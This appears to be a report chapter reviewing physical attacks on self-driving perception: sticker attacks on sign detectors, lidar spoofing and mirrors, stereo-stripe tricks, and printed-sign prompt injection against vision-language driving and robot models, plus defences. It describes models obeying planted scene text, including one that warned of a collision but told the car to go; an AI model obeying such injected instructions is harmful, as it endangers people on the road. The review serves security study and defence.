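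Waymo could learn more by experiment. For example, it could randomly assign blocked cars to play a spoken warning that police are on their way or to stay silent, then compare how long people remain in front of each group. The horn in the bridge game was a crude version of the same idea.

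## Stickers on traffic signs, tested on cars that are on sale

A person who puts a sticker on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car wants it to miss the sign or see something that isn't there, while human drivers notice nothing odd. The idea drew wide press coverage in 2017 and is still the usual example of how to attack a self-driving car. For years, nearly all the evidence came from sign-recognition models that researchers ran on their own computers. Researchers have only recently tested stickers on several cars that are on sale, and most of the stickers failed.

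### The original stickers

Most later work refers to an attack called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign, and their model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They made the strips resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

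So that the pattern keeps working as a car approaches, RP2 optimises it over many views at once. The researchers photographed signs from different positions and in different light, then varied the photos further by cropping them and changing their brightness. Slightly simplified, their program searches for the pattern *δ* that minimises

λ‖*M*·*δ*‖ + the average over all photos *x*ᵢ of *J*( *f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M*·*δ*)), *y*\* ).

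The error *J* is small when the model's output *f* is close to *y*\*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. *T*ᵢ rotates and shrinks the pattern to match how the sign appears in photo *i*. The mask *M* confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term keeps it small. The full version also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. A pattern that works well across all the photos has a good chance of also working from positions that nobody photographed.

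In the laboratory, the best stickers worked from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away. The researchers also filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car driving towards it at up to 20 mph. The model classified the sign as a speed limit in 84.8% of the frames they sampled, and it classified every frame correctly when the sign had no stickers.

The researchers got these results on a model that they had built themselves and knew completely. It was also a classifier, which names the sign in a picture already cropped around it, and the researchers did the cropping by hand. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that two common detectors still recognised the altered signs.

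In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) replied by adapting RP2 to a detector called YOLO v2. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so it could detect the stop sign in any of 1,805 boxes. The new version of RP2 lowers the highest stop-sign probability in any box until it falls below the detector's threshold. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 63.5% of video frames when it had stickers on it, and in 72.5% when a poster covered the whole sign. The poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, a detector it wasn't designed for, in 40.2% of outdoor frames.

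This is a hiding attack, which makes a real sign go undetected. An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign that doesn't exist. Eykholt and colleagues had preliminary results for appearing attacks too, but left moving vehicles and real autonomous cars to future work.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) continued that work in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using four cars that they borrowed or rented. They presented the results in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from four of five brands (Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai). As part of an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not disclose which four. None of the cars was a robotaxi. In each, a camera behind the windscreen reads signs, which the car then displays to a human driver.

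Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked on physical signs against models they weren't designed for. These were RP2, SIB (from *Seeing isn't Believing*, 2018) and FTE (from Jia and colleagues, 2022). Carmakers keep their software secret, so this had to be a black-box test, and the researchers designed the patterns on two public substitute models, YOLO v5 and a recent Faster R-CNN.

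None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the original researchers' advice. In the original set-ups, the rebuilt attacks fooled detectors in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames, compared with the published figures of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor copies therefore probably don't explain the results on the cars.

One car, which the paper calls C2, could read both stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. C1 read only stop signs, and C3 and C4 read only speed limit signs. These five pairs of car and sign, with three attacks and two substitute models, gave 30 combinations. The researchers ran each one three times on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign and driving at 5 mph, the highest speed allowed there. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it,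 which is before passing a stop sign and while passing a speed limit sign.

The cars displayed every unaltered sign. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, the three attacks had transferred to other models at an average rate of 51.6%.

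The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it fooled none of these four. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but one version of it fooled C2 every time.

The average of 6.67% isn't very reassuring for the owner of a C2, because two of the six patterns aimed at that car's stop-sign detection worked. An attacker could also rent the same model and keep trying patterns in private. But an attacker can't choose which cars will drive past the sign, and the two patterns that worked on C2 had no effect on C1. None of the speed-limit patterns fooled C2. Wang and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer tuned detection differently for the two kinds of sign, and they reported the weakness to the company.

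They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands. They tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and a brand may well use different cameras or software in different models.

### Cars that remember signs

To find out why the success rate was low, Wang and colleagues parked each car and showed it a sign for one to three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. Many driving systems keep track of an object for up to about three seconds after it disappears from view, but C2, C3 and C4 stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after driving past.

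A car with such a memory retains a sign after registering it once, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car might register the sign, while an appearing attack only has to work once.

Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works 80% of the time at each. The hiding attack must work all five times, so it succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The appearing attack needs to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or over 99.9%. Earlier papers, including *Seeing isn't Believing*, counted the share of video frames in which the attack fooled the detector. Both attacks would score 80% by that measure.

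Wang and colleagues' own metrics give the same results. When the success rate at each of *m* moments is *x*, their formulas reduce to *x*ᵐ for hiding attacks and 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ for appearing attacks. The gap between the two is widest when *x* is 50%. With five moments, a hiding attack then succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%.

In practice the success rate varies with distance, so the full formula divides the approach into *n* stretches with success rates *f*₁ to *f*ₙ:

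success of hiding = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*), where *m* = *d*/(*v* × *t*).

Here *d* is the distance at which the car normally starts to detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is how long it needs to see the sign to remember it. An attack can fail overall if it works poorly over just one range of distances. Against the model it was designed for, RP2 hid a stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances, but Wang and colleagues put it at 6.6% against a car that remembers signs.

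They also tested the three stop-sign attacks on six detectors that the attacks were not designed for. The table shows those results alongside the published rates and the tests on cars.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Frames fooled, six other detectors | Estimated success if the car remembers signs | Combinations that worked on real cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
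| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

The estimates are much closer than the published rates to what happened on the cars, and Wang and colleagues conclude that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed. The results for individual cars don't fit that explanation very well. C1 has no memory for signs and should have been the easiest to fool, but all six attacks failed on it. C2 has such a memory, and it was the only car that any attack fooled. Most of the sticker patterns probably failed because they didn't transfer to the cars' detectors.

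The formula also treats the detection moments as independent, which they are not. Two frames taken half a second apart show the same sticker in nearly the same light, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the other. If the five moments in the example were perfectly linked, the hiding attack would succeed 80% of the time instead of 33%. In the tests on the cars, every combination either always worked or never did, which suggests that the moments are strongly linked.

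The test's low speed probably also made the cars look more resistant to attack than they would be in ordinary traffic. A sign that a car can detect from 30 metres away stays in view for about 13 seconds at 5 mph, but for less than 3 seconds at 25 mph. If the car needs one second to remember a sign, it gets 13 chances at the lower speed and fewer than three at the higher. For an attack that works 80% of the time at each chance, the formula gives a success rate of 5% at 5 mph and 55% at 25 mph. An attack that occasionally fails to fool the car could therefore have failed on the parking roof and still be dangerous on an ordinary street.

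### What three runs can prove

Three failures in three runs are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails three times in a row is (1 − *p*)³. Setting this to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63, so at 95% confidence each of the 28 failed combinations could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. By the same calculation, the true rate for each of the two successful combinations could be as low as 37%.

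Wang and colleagues write that they couldn't calculate statistical significance for single combinations, because three identical results have no variance. The bound of 63% can still be calculated, because it doesn't require variance. They also argue that a few more runs would be unlikely to change anything, since the car has many chances to detect the sign in each run. That is reasonable, but conditions such as the angle of the sun are the same throughout a run, so many frames from one run provide less evidence than the same number spread over many runs.

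All 84 runs failed, and pooling them would give a much tighter upper limit of 3.5% on the success rate, but only if that rate were the same for all 28 combinations. Two other combinations worked every time, so the rates clearly differ between combinations, and a low average could hide another one that works quite often.

With *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. The limit is about 10% after 30 runs without a success, 5% after 59, and 1% after 299. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for 42 runs, or about three minutes a run. They decided against doing 30 runs for each of their 14 signs because the light would have changed too much during the test. Testing one worrying pattern 59 times on one car would take about three hours, which just fits into an afternoon of steady light.

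Anyone designing an approval test for vehicles would have to decide which limit is low enough. A sticker stays on the sign, so if 1,000 cars of a vulnerable model pass the sign in a day and the cameras in 1% of them miss it, ten cars a day get no warning. Most of those cars would have an attentive driver who sees the sign anyway.

### Making a sign appear

If cars remember signs, appearing attacks should work better on real cars than hiding attacks, and a later experiment suggests that they do. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that detectors mistake for signs. Two of the researchers had also worked on the NDSS test. The pictures look like street art or a logo. They contain no written commands, unlike the printed instructions other researchers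 have used against vehicles that read text.

The team drove two production cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, with the picture either straight ahead or off to one side. A passenger in the back seat watched the displays. The attack was meant to make one car show a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a children-crossing sign. It succeeded in 97% of all drives. After each drive the researchers moved the car away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory, so one success couldn't carry over into the next run.

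Ten drives per scenario is a clear improvement on three, but two cars is a very small sample. In tests of a detector without a car, the team's fake stop sign fooled it in 85.4% of frames on sunny days and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that a car that stores the signs it detects would still register the fake one every time at night, because a single detection is enough. They didn't report a night test on the production cars.

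Of 121 people shown the pictures, 21% thought they saw a real sign, so most would not brake for one. The pictures are not especially well camouflaged, since only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. That was still about three times the share for the older SIB and FTE patterns.

A wrong symbol on a dashboard also doesn't mean the car would crash. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where a car stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten runs. Three comparison attacks from earlier work never made it stop, because the car recognised them too late to react. A human driver would probably ignore a 5 km/h limit on a motorway, but a car that sets its own speed from detected signs might brake hard in front of other traffic.

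### Fooling the sensors themselves

An attacker can also interfere with a car's sensors, so that even a perfect sign detector would receive false data. USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025) notes that researchers usually study the effects in simulation because of cost and safety. Simulation can show that a false reading would cause a crash if everything else works as the programmers assumed. Some recent experiments used whole vehicles, though mostly research vehicles at low speed.

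Lidar spoofing is among the best tested of these attacks. The attacker fires laser pulses at the car's lidar to overwrite the real reflections, making an object vanish or a phantom appear. Earlier experiments were limited to ranges of 15 metres and target speeds of 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that tracks the lidar with an infrared camera and can aim at it from 110 metres away. Against a car moving at 60 km/h, the attack hid objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, which is about its braking distance.

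In that high-speed test the target was the sensor on a moving car. Sato and colleagues also attacked a small research vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, and it ran into a dummy car. This tested a whole vehicle, but at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. Nobody has used the attack to make a self-driving car crash at 60 km/h, because that would be dangerous. The attack also takes specialist equipment and skill, which the street incidents with robotaxis did not. Some newer lidars check whether a returning pulse is their own, which blocks many older attacks. The team designed a version of the attack that gets past this check, and it worked until the car was 40 metres away.

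Mirrors are far cheaper. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used them to deflect a lidar's beams, which can create a phantom obstacle or hide a real one. They presented a version of the paper in August 2026, and its abstract appears in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). A 0.18-square-metre mirror costing under $60 made the software report a vehicle that wasn't there. The team tested this on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, where the error led to emergency braking, and then built the effect into a simulator. A mirror needs no electronics and doesn't have to be aimed at a moving target, so this is the closest of the sensor attacks to something a vandal could do.

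At the same conference, Calipari and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich described an attack that covers a lidar or camera with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. They tested it in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees disturbed the vehicle's estimate of its own movement and its detection of lanes, which could send it into the oncoming lane. The object detector's confidence barely dropped even though it placed objects in the wrong positions, so a system that monitors only confidence would miss the problem. The attacker has to reach the car to apply the film, as with ordinary opaque tape, but opaque tape blinds the sensor, which should be easier for the car to detect.

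Scratches on a camera lens can also change the distances that a model estimates from the camera's images, according to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). This result is about one component, not about how a car drives.

Stripes can have a similar effect on stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the two cameras and *D* the sideways shift of an object between the two images, its distance is

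*Z* = *f* × *B* / *D*.

The system finds *D* by searching for the best match between the images. On a striped surface, a match that is off by one whole stripe looks almost as good as the right one. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the system may calculate a shift of 40 pixels, which puts the object at 7.5 metres, or 20 pixels, which puts it at 15 metres.

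In September 2026, the University of Florida announced in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* that this weakness affects several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The researchers projected a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle, and the system following it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. They used simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site. The university says the error was big enough to trigger braking, which is somewhat weaker evidence than a car that brakes. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, said a striped fence could cause the same error without an attacker. That gives manufacturers a reason to fix it even if they think attacks are unlikely. Her team has developed changes to both the algorithms and the AI models.

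Plain stripes don't always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch with a simple repeated pattern at 7 metres, and the system estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. The patch didn't have much effect until the spacing of the pattern was optimised. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage that blends a whole vehicle into the background of the depth map. It tested the camouflage's effect on driving in simulated traffic, with Baidu's open-source Apollo system driving the car.

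Using several kinds of sensor is the natural defence, since stripes don't affect a lidar and lidar spoofing doesn't affect a camera. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies, warns that attackers can target the step that combines the sensors' data. In its example, infrared light makes a phantom object appear to the camera while a laser makes the same object appear to the lidar. So far this attack has only been simulated, and the attacker would have to keep two devices aligned on a moving car. The review also identifies the scarcity of real-world testing as a gap in the field, and this applies to defences too. In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) detected laser attacks on cameras with over 90% accuracy on a compact computer, but they tested a component, not a whole car.

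### No known criminal use

There is no documented criminal use of any of these methods on the road. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, spoke at VehicleSec in August 2026 about attacks on cars more broadly, including the remote takeovers that researchers have demonstrated for 15 years. In his abstract, published by USENIX, he wrote that there is "little evidence of similar attacks 'in the wild'". In another talk there, André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor said that confirmed incidents are still mostly vehicle theft and chip tuning, in which people alter a car's engine software.

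Criminals may have no reason to fool a sign detector, because it is hard to see who would profit when a stranger's car misses a stop sign. Someone who just wants to cause harm can pull the sign down or cover it with a bin bag, which also works on human drivers and requires no machine learning. An optimised sticker is less conspicuous, but that would matter mainly to an attacker who wants a crash to look like the car's fault.

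Such an attack could also go unrecognised, because if a car ran a stop sign, investigators might blame the software or the driver and never examine the sign for stickers. But a sticker stays in place and affects every vulnerable car that passes, so a company with records from a large fleet could look for junctions where its cars repeatedly miss a sign that is on the map. An auditor could put a few altered signs on a closed section of the company's routes and see how long it takes anyone to notice.

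## Printed instructions shown to vehicles that read text

A sticker attack hides a real sign or imitates one. If a vehicle's software can read text, an attacker can also try showing it written instructions.

An ordinary sign detector chooses from a fixed list, such as stop signs and speed limits. A board with a sentence on it isn't on the list, so the detector ignores it or mistakes it for something else. A vision-language model has no such list. It converts the camera image and the developer's written instructions into the same kind of internal representation, and a language model then produces an answer from both:

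*y* = *f*ₗ( *f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*) ).

Here *f*ᵥ encodes the image *I*, *f*ₜ encodes the developer's prompt *p*, and *f*ₗ generates the answer *y*, which in a driving system might be "brake". If the image contains legible words, *f*ₗ receives their meaning along with that of the prompt, and the formula doesn't mark which words came from the developer. A sign can therefore carry a prompt injection, as a web page or an email can for a chatbot.

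Developers can't simply make the model ignore all writing, because drivers have to obey some of it. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem trust boundary confusion. The same sign telling traffic to turn right may lead cars around a roadblock, point to a car park, or lure them off a cliff, and a car should obey it only at the roadblock.

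### The CHAI experiments

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether signs could take over three systems built on vision-language models, and then a small robotic car. The attacker can show a sign or a screen to the vehicle's cameras but can't touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker can also send the model test images and see its answers, and knows its task and system prompt. The researchers justify assuming knowledge of the prompt by saying that such prompts often leak or appear in product documentation. Assuming the attacker can query the model is generous for a robotaxi, because its operator has no reason to give strangers that access. An attacker would probably have to practise on a substitute.

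The researchers searched for effective signs in two stages. A language model proposed short phrases and received feedback on which ones had worked. A search program then tried combinations of phrase and appearance on *n* photos at once, looking for the sign *π* that maximises

Σᵢ 1[ *f*(*p*, *g*(*I*ᵢ, *π*)) = *t*ᵢ ].

In this formula, *g* pastes the sign into photo *I*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ is the answer the attacker wants, and the bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer. Using many photos matters for the same reason as with stickers. In the drone-landing test with GPT-4o, signs optimised for a single photo worked 84% of the time on that photo but only 48% of the time on new ones. A sign optimised for many photos worked 73% of the time on those photos and 71% of the time on new ones.

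The first of the three systems, DriveLM, is a research system that asks a model a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then chooses an action. The second picks a roof for a drone's emergency landing. The third, CloudTrack, helps a drone find a vehicle that matches a description. Each ran on either GPT-4o or InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on images not used in the search.

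| System | Model | Without a sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL2.5 | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% |
| CloudTrack | InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The paper's headline success rates are 81.8% for DriveLM and up to 95.5% for CloudTrack, both measured on the images used in the search. However, the highest rate for CloudTrack in the paper's tables is 92.5%. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes the DriveLM result as success "on driverless cars", but the researchers used photos from a public driving dataset.

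Without a sign, InternVL2.5 already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time in DriveLM. If the sign never turned a wrong answer into a right one, it switched the model to the attacker's answer on about 27% of the remaining photos, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o is easier to command because it reads better.

For the physical test, the researchers put a second vehicle in front of the robotic car, so the correct command was to stop. They printed the signs and photographed the scene through the car's camera, varying the light and the positions. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to move forward in 4.3% of photos without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the vehicle in front, and 92.5% with a sign off to the side. InternVL2.5 gave the wrong command in 17.4% of photos without a sign, 54.3% with a sign on the vehicle, and 42.1% with a sign off to the side. These figures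 are not collision rates.

One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still directed the car to go because the sign suggested it was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed DriveLM's decision, so passers-by who could read only English might not notice anything wrong.

### The plain signs that failed

Holding up a sign doesn't always work. In two of the paper's examples, someone showed DriveLM a plain sign telling it to go while pedestrians were crossing, and it correctly decided to stop. One of the signs worked after the researchers changed its colours but not its wording. The researchers don't fully understand why appearance matters so much.

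The choice of words usually matters more than the colours. In the landing test with GPT-4o, the full method succeeded 72.8% of the time. The phrases found by the search succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain black and white, while words from an earlier method succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even with optimised colours. The gap between the full method and black-and-white signs was smaller in an attack that tried to make DriveLM drive on, with success rates of 84.2% and 66.2%. An amateur with a marker pen would probably do worse than the researchers, but the two failed examples don't show that plain signs are harmless.

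### Why other tests found lower and higher rates

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, used a simpler attack with no optimisation. They photographed a table where a robot arm sorts fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, with one of 20 printed notes in each photo, and asked three models to plan the arm's next move. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never caused the errors that the attacks aimed for.

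These averages include notes that never worked, such as five that resembled ordinary labels. Notes posing as official notices succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had worded the task. CHAI's rates are higher partly because it reports results for signs selected because they work. An attacker needs only one good note, so the best note's success rate is a better measure of the risk than the average.

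In nearly every successful attack, the model's explanation mentioned the note and deferred to it. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention and write that it always complied when it did mention the note. But by their own counts, Qwen complied in about 90 trials and explicitly rejected the note in about 345, so it complied in roughly a fifth of the trials where it mentioned the note. By the same calculation, GPT-4o complied in about three quarters and Gemini in just under 60%. These counts are approximate because they rely on keyword matching, but Qwen may well also have been better at refusing.

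Chang and colleagues found even lower rates. With no defence, misleading text changed the plans of seven models in 0% to 11.5% of cases. The text was small and sat in a corner of the picture, and the tasks were photo editing and handling household objects. An attack counted as a success if the model's plan was closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's. GPT-5 was never misled, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful warnings, such as a notice that an appliance was out of order. A car that ignored real road-closure signs this often could still score perfectly on a test that contained only hostile signs.

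*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation and over 80% on a small ground vehicle with a camera. The attacker can't query the deployed system and doesn't know what its user has asked, but uses other models to choose the text and its position in advance. This suggests that an attacker may not need the system prompt, although CHAI assumes one does. But the tasks ranged from answering questions about a scene to navigation, and giving a wrong answer is a much less serious failure than steering a vehicle the wrong way.

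Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked the same kind of driving model with printed patterns instead of words, placing the patterns on simulated bus shelters and billboards. Three driving models recommended the attacker's dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of video frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a pattern. The errors typically lasted six to eight consecutive frames, half a second apart. A car at 30 km/h, the speed used in the crossing test, travels about 25 metres in three seconds, so briefly waiting for the error to pass might not help.

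Patterns made without the target model have varied widely in how well they work on it. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), patterns made for one driving model kept 73% to 91% of their effectiveness on the others. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) built patterns on substitute models and added them to driving photos. These patterns fooled GPT-4o 40.3% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4 only 14.5%. Chang and colleagues spread faint noise over the whole image, which worked over 94% of the time on the model they optimised it for but almost never on GPT-4o.

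A rate of 80% in this literature can therefore refer to photos, video frames or complete runs, and to the best sign or the average one. CHAI came closest to measuring complete runs in its test of a simulated drone, which always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign. With a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. This is stronger evidence than success on 92% of separate photos, because the attack had to keep working throughout a flight as the drone's view changed.

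The models also become outdated quickly. GPT-4o, the target in many of these tests, came out in 2024, and much more capable models had replaced it by late 2026. Newer models could be easier to command if they read text better, or harder if they have better judgement, and the older results can't show which effect is larger.

### From photos to cars in traffic

None of these experiments used a robotaxi or a car on sale. Waymo's robotaxis do have a vision-language model in their driving system, alongside a separate network that locates objects. Fernandez and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that manufacturers typically don't disclose these details, so outsiders can't easily tell which other production vehicles use such models.

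Ling and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that these models were still too slow for safety-critical control and mostly served as auxiliary components. Developers are trying to give them a larger role. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested driving models that combine written reasoning with a planned path, including Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. It fed them corrupted text rather than signs, and some of the resulting errors made the simulated car collide or leave the road. A benchmark in Liao, Qi and colleagues' *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) also inserts hostile text directly into the model's prompt. That is a useful test of the model, but a pedestrian could not carry out the same attack with a printed sign.

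The effect a sign could have on a car like Waymo's depends on the manoeuvre it specifies. If the sign tells the car to drive at a pedestrian, the lidar still detects the pedestrian, and both the planner and the separate check on the path should reject the command. A turn into a clear side street is harder to catch, because there is no obstacle and the command may conflict only with the map or the planned route. Almost nothing would overrule a sign saying that the road is closed, since designers want a car to be cautious when in doubt. A person with a printed sign therefore seems more likely to delay or divert such a car than to cause a crash.

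This reasoning is based on Waymo's published outline of its design, not on tests. A car that relies on cameras alone would have fewer independent checks on the model. A separate pedestrian detector could still provide one, unless it used the same image encoder and shared its weaknesses.

Only a test of the whole vehicle can show whether these layers work. On a closed track, testers could show a car hostile signs, real temporary signs and irrelevant writing, with a soft dummy crossing the road in some runs. They would also need runs with no sign, because some systems drive badly even without interference. *ReasonBreak* found that Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road in simulation under normal conditions. It also found that an attack can hide one failure by causing another, for instance when it pushes a car already off course onto a different path. Testers can't detect this by comparing the model's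 answer with the correct one. They have to let the car keep driving, so that each error affects what it sees next.

Testers should record what the language model recommended as well as what the car did. If a sign fools the model in every run but the lidar prevents a collision each time, the crash count would be zero even though the car depended entirely on its last safeguard. Useful measurements include the distance at which the sign starts to work, how long the error lasts and which component corrects it.

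As with stickers, testers need 59 runs without a successful attack to put the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate at 5%. Testing four hostile signs in two kinds of light would take 472 runs, or about 24 hours at three minutes each. A red team would then have to try new wording adapted to the car.

### Treating text in the scene as data

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore commands that appear in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues compared this with asking the model to check its own plan in a separate query, and with covering all text in the image before the model processes it. The table shows how often their printed commands still succeeded against each defence.

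| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Separate check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o has a serious weakness that the 6.7% figure does not show. When the operator's command spelled out the sorting rule, two of the notes still worked every time despite the instruction to ignore them. None of the defences reduced performance on the ordinary sorting task, but that task required no reading. Covering all text would also stop a car from reading road signs.

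The notes also weren't designed to get past the defences. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tests similar defences, including having another model extract the text from an image and remove suspicious instructions, but doesn't adapt its attacks to them either. The results are therefore best read as showing how well the defences work against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

Chang and colleagues tried to keep useful signs working by dividing the task among three models. The first extracts any instructions from the scene, the second judges whether to follow them, and the third plans the action. With this setup, misleading text succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases. Six of the seven systems followed at least 90% of helpful text, including GPT-5, whose rate rose from 3.7% to 97%. DeepSeek followed only 38%.

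Extracting the text without judging it made some systems more vulnerable. For Gemini, the success rate of misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36.0%, presumably because the extraction step drew attention to words that the model would otherwise have ignored. The full arrangement also needs several model calls, which may take too long for a moving car. And a judge can reject an absurd command much more easily than a plausible one, such as a fake roadworks notice that may contain exactly the same words as a real one.

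### Checking signs and limiting commands

A car could compare a sign with its map, which should show permanent stop signs and one-way streets. But Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) noted when they presented *CHAI* at a conference that not all signs stay in one place. Temporary signs, such as those at roadworks or in a construction worker's hands, are the easiest to fake and the ones a car most needs to be able to read. Lidar can't show whether a sign is genuine either, because it would detect a board by the road in both cases.

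Another option is to accept instructions only from authenticated sources, such as those with a digital signature the car can verify. UC Santa Cruz lists authentication among the team's plans for future work. But according to the 2025 paper, authentication works best with a small, known group, such as the members of a household. On a public street, a car may have to obey a stranger who warns it about a flooded road. The team has not measured how well authentication or a map check would work.

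Developers can also limit what the language model can command. It might be able to request that the car slow down, stop or contact a remote worker, but not release the brakes or cancel another component's warning about a pedestrian. A sign with the instruction to go would then have no effect while someone was crossing, however it was worded. The model could still help with a burning vehicle or a closed road, because those call for more caution.

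The drawback is that anyone could stop the car with a sheet of paper. People already stop self-driving cars one at a time by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet, but a poster could stop every car that passes until somebody takes it down. If a remote worker can tell from the first car's camera image that the sign is fake, they could clear that location for the rest of the fleet.

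## Users who taught or talked chatbots into misbehaving, from Tay to a car dealer's assistant

A chatbot user's message goes straight to the model that writes the answer, whereas a hostile sign has to get past a car's other sensors before it changes how the car drives. Twitter users took advantage of this direct access with Microsoft's Tay in 2016, and in December 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to "agree" to sell a car for a dollar.

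### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old woman, on 23 March 2016. It chatted on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, and Microsoft promised it would get smarter the more people talked to it. The company took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, some of which denied the Holocaust or called for a race war.

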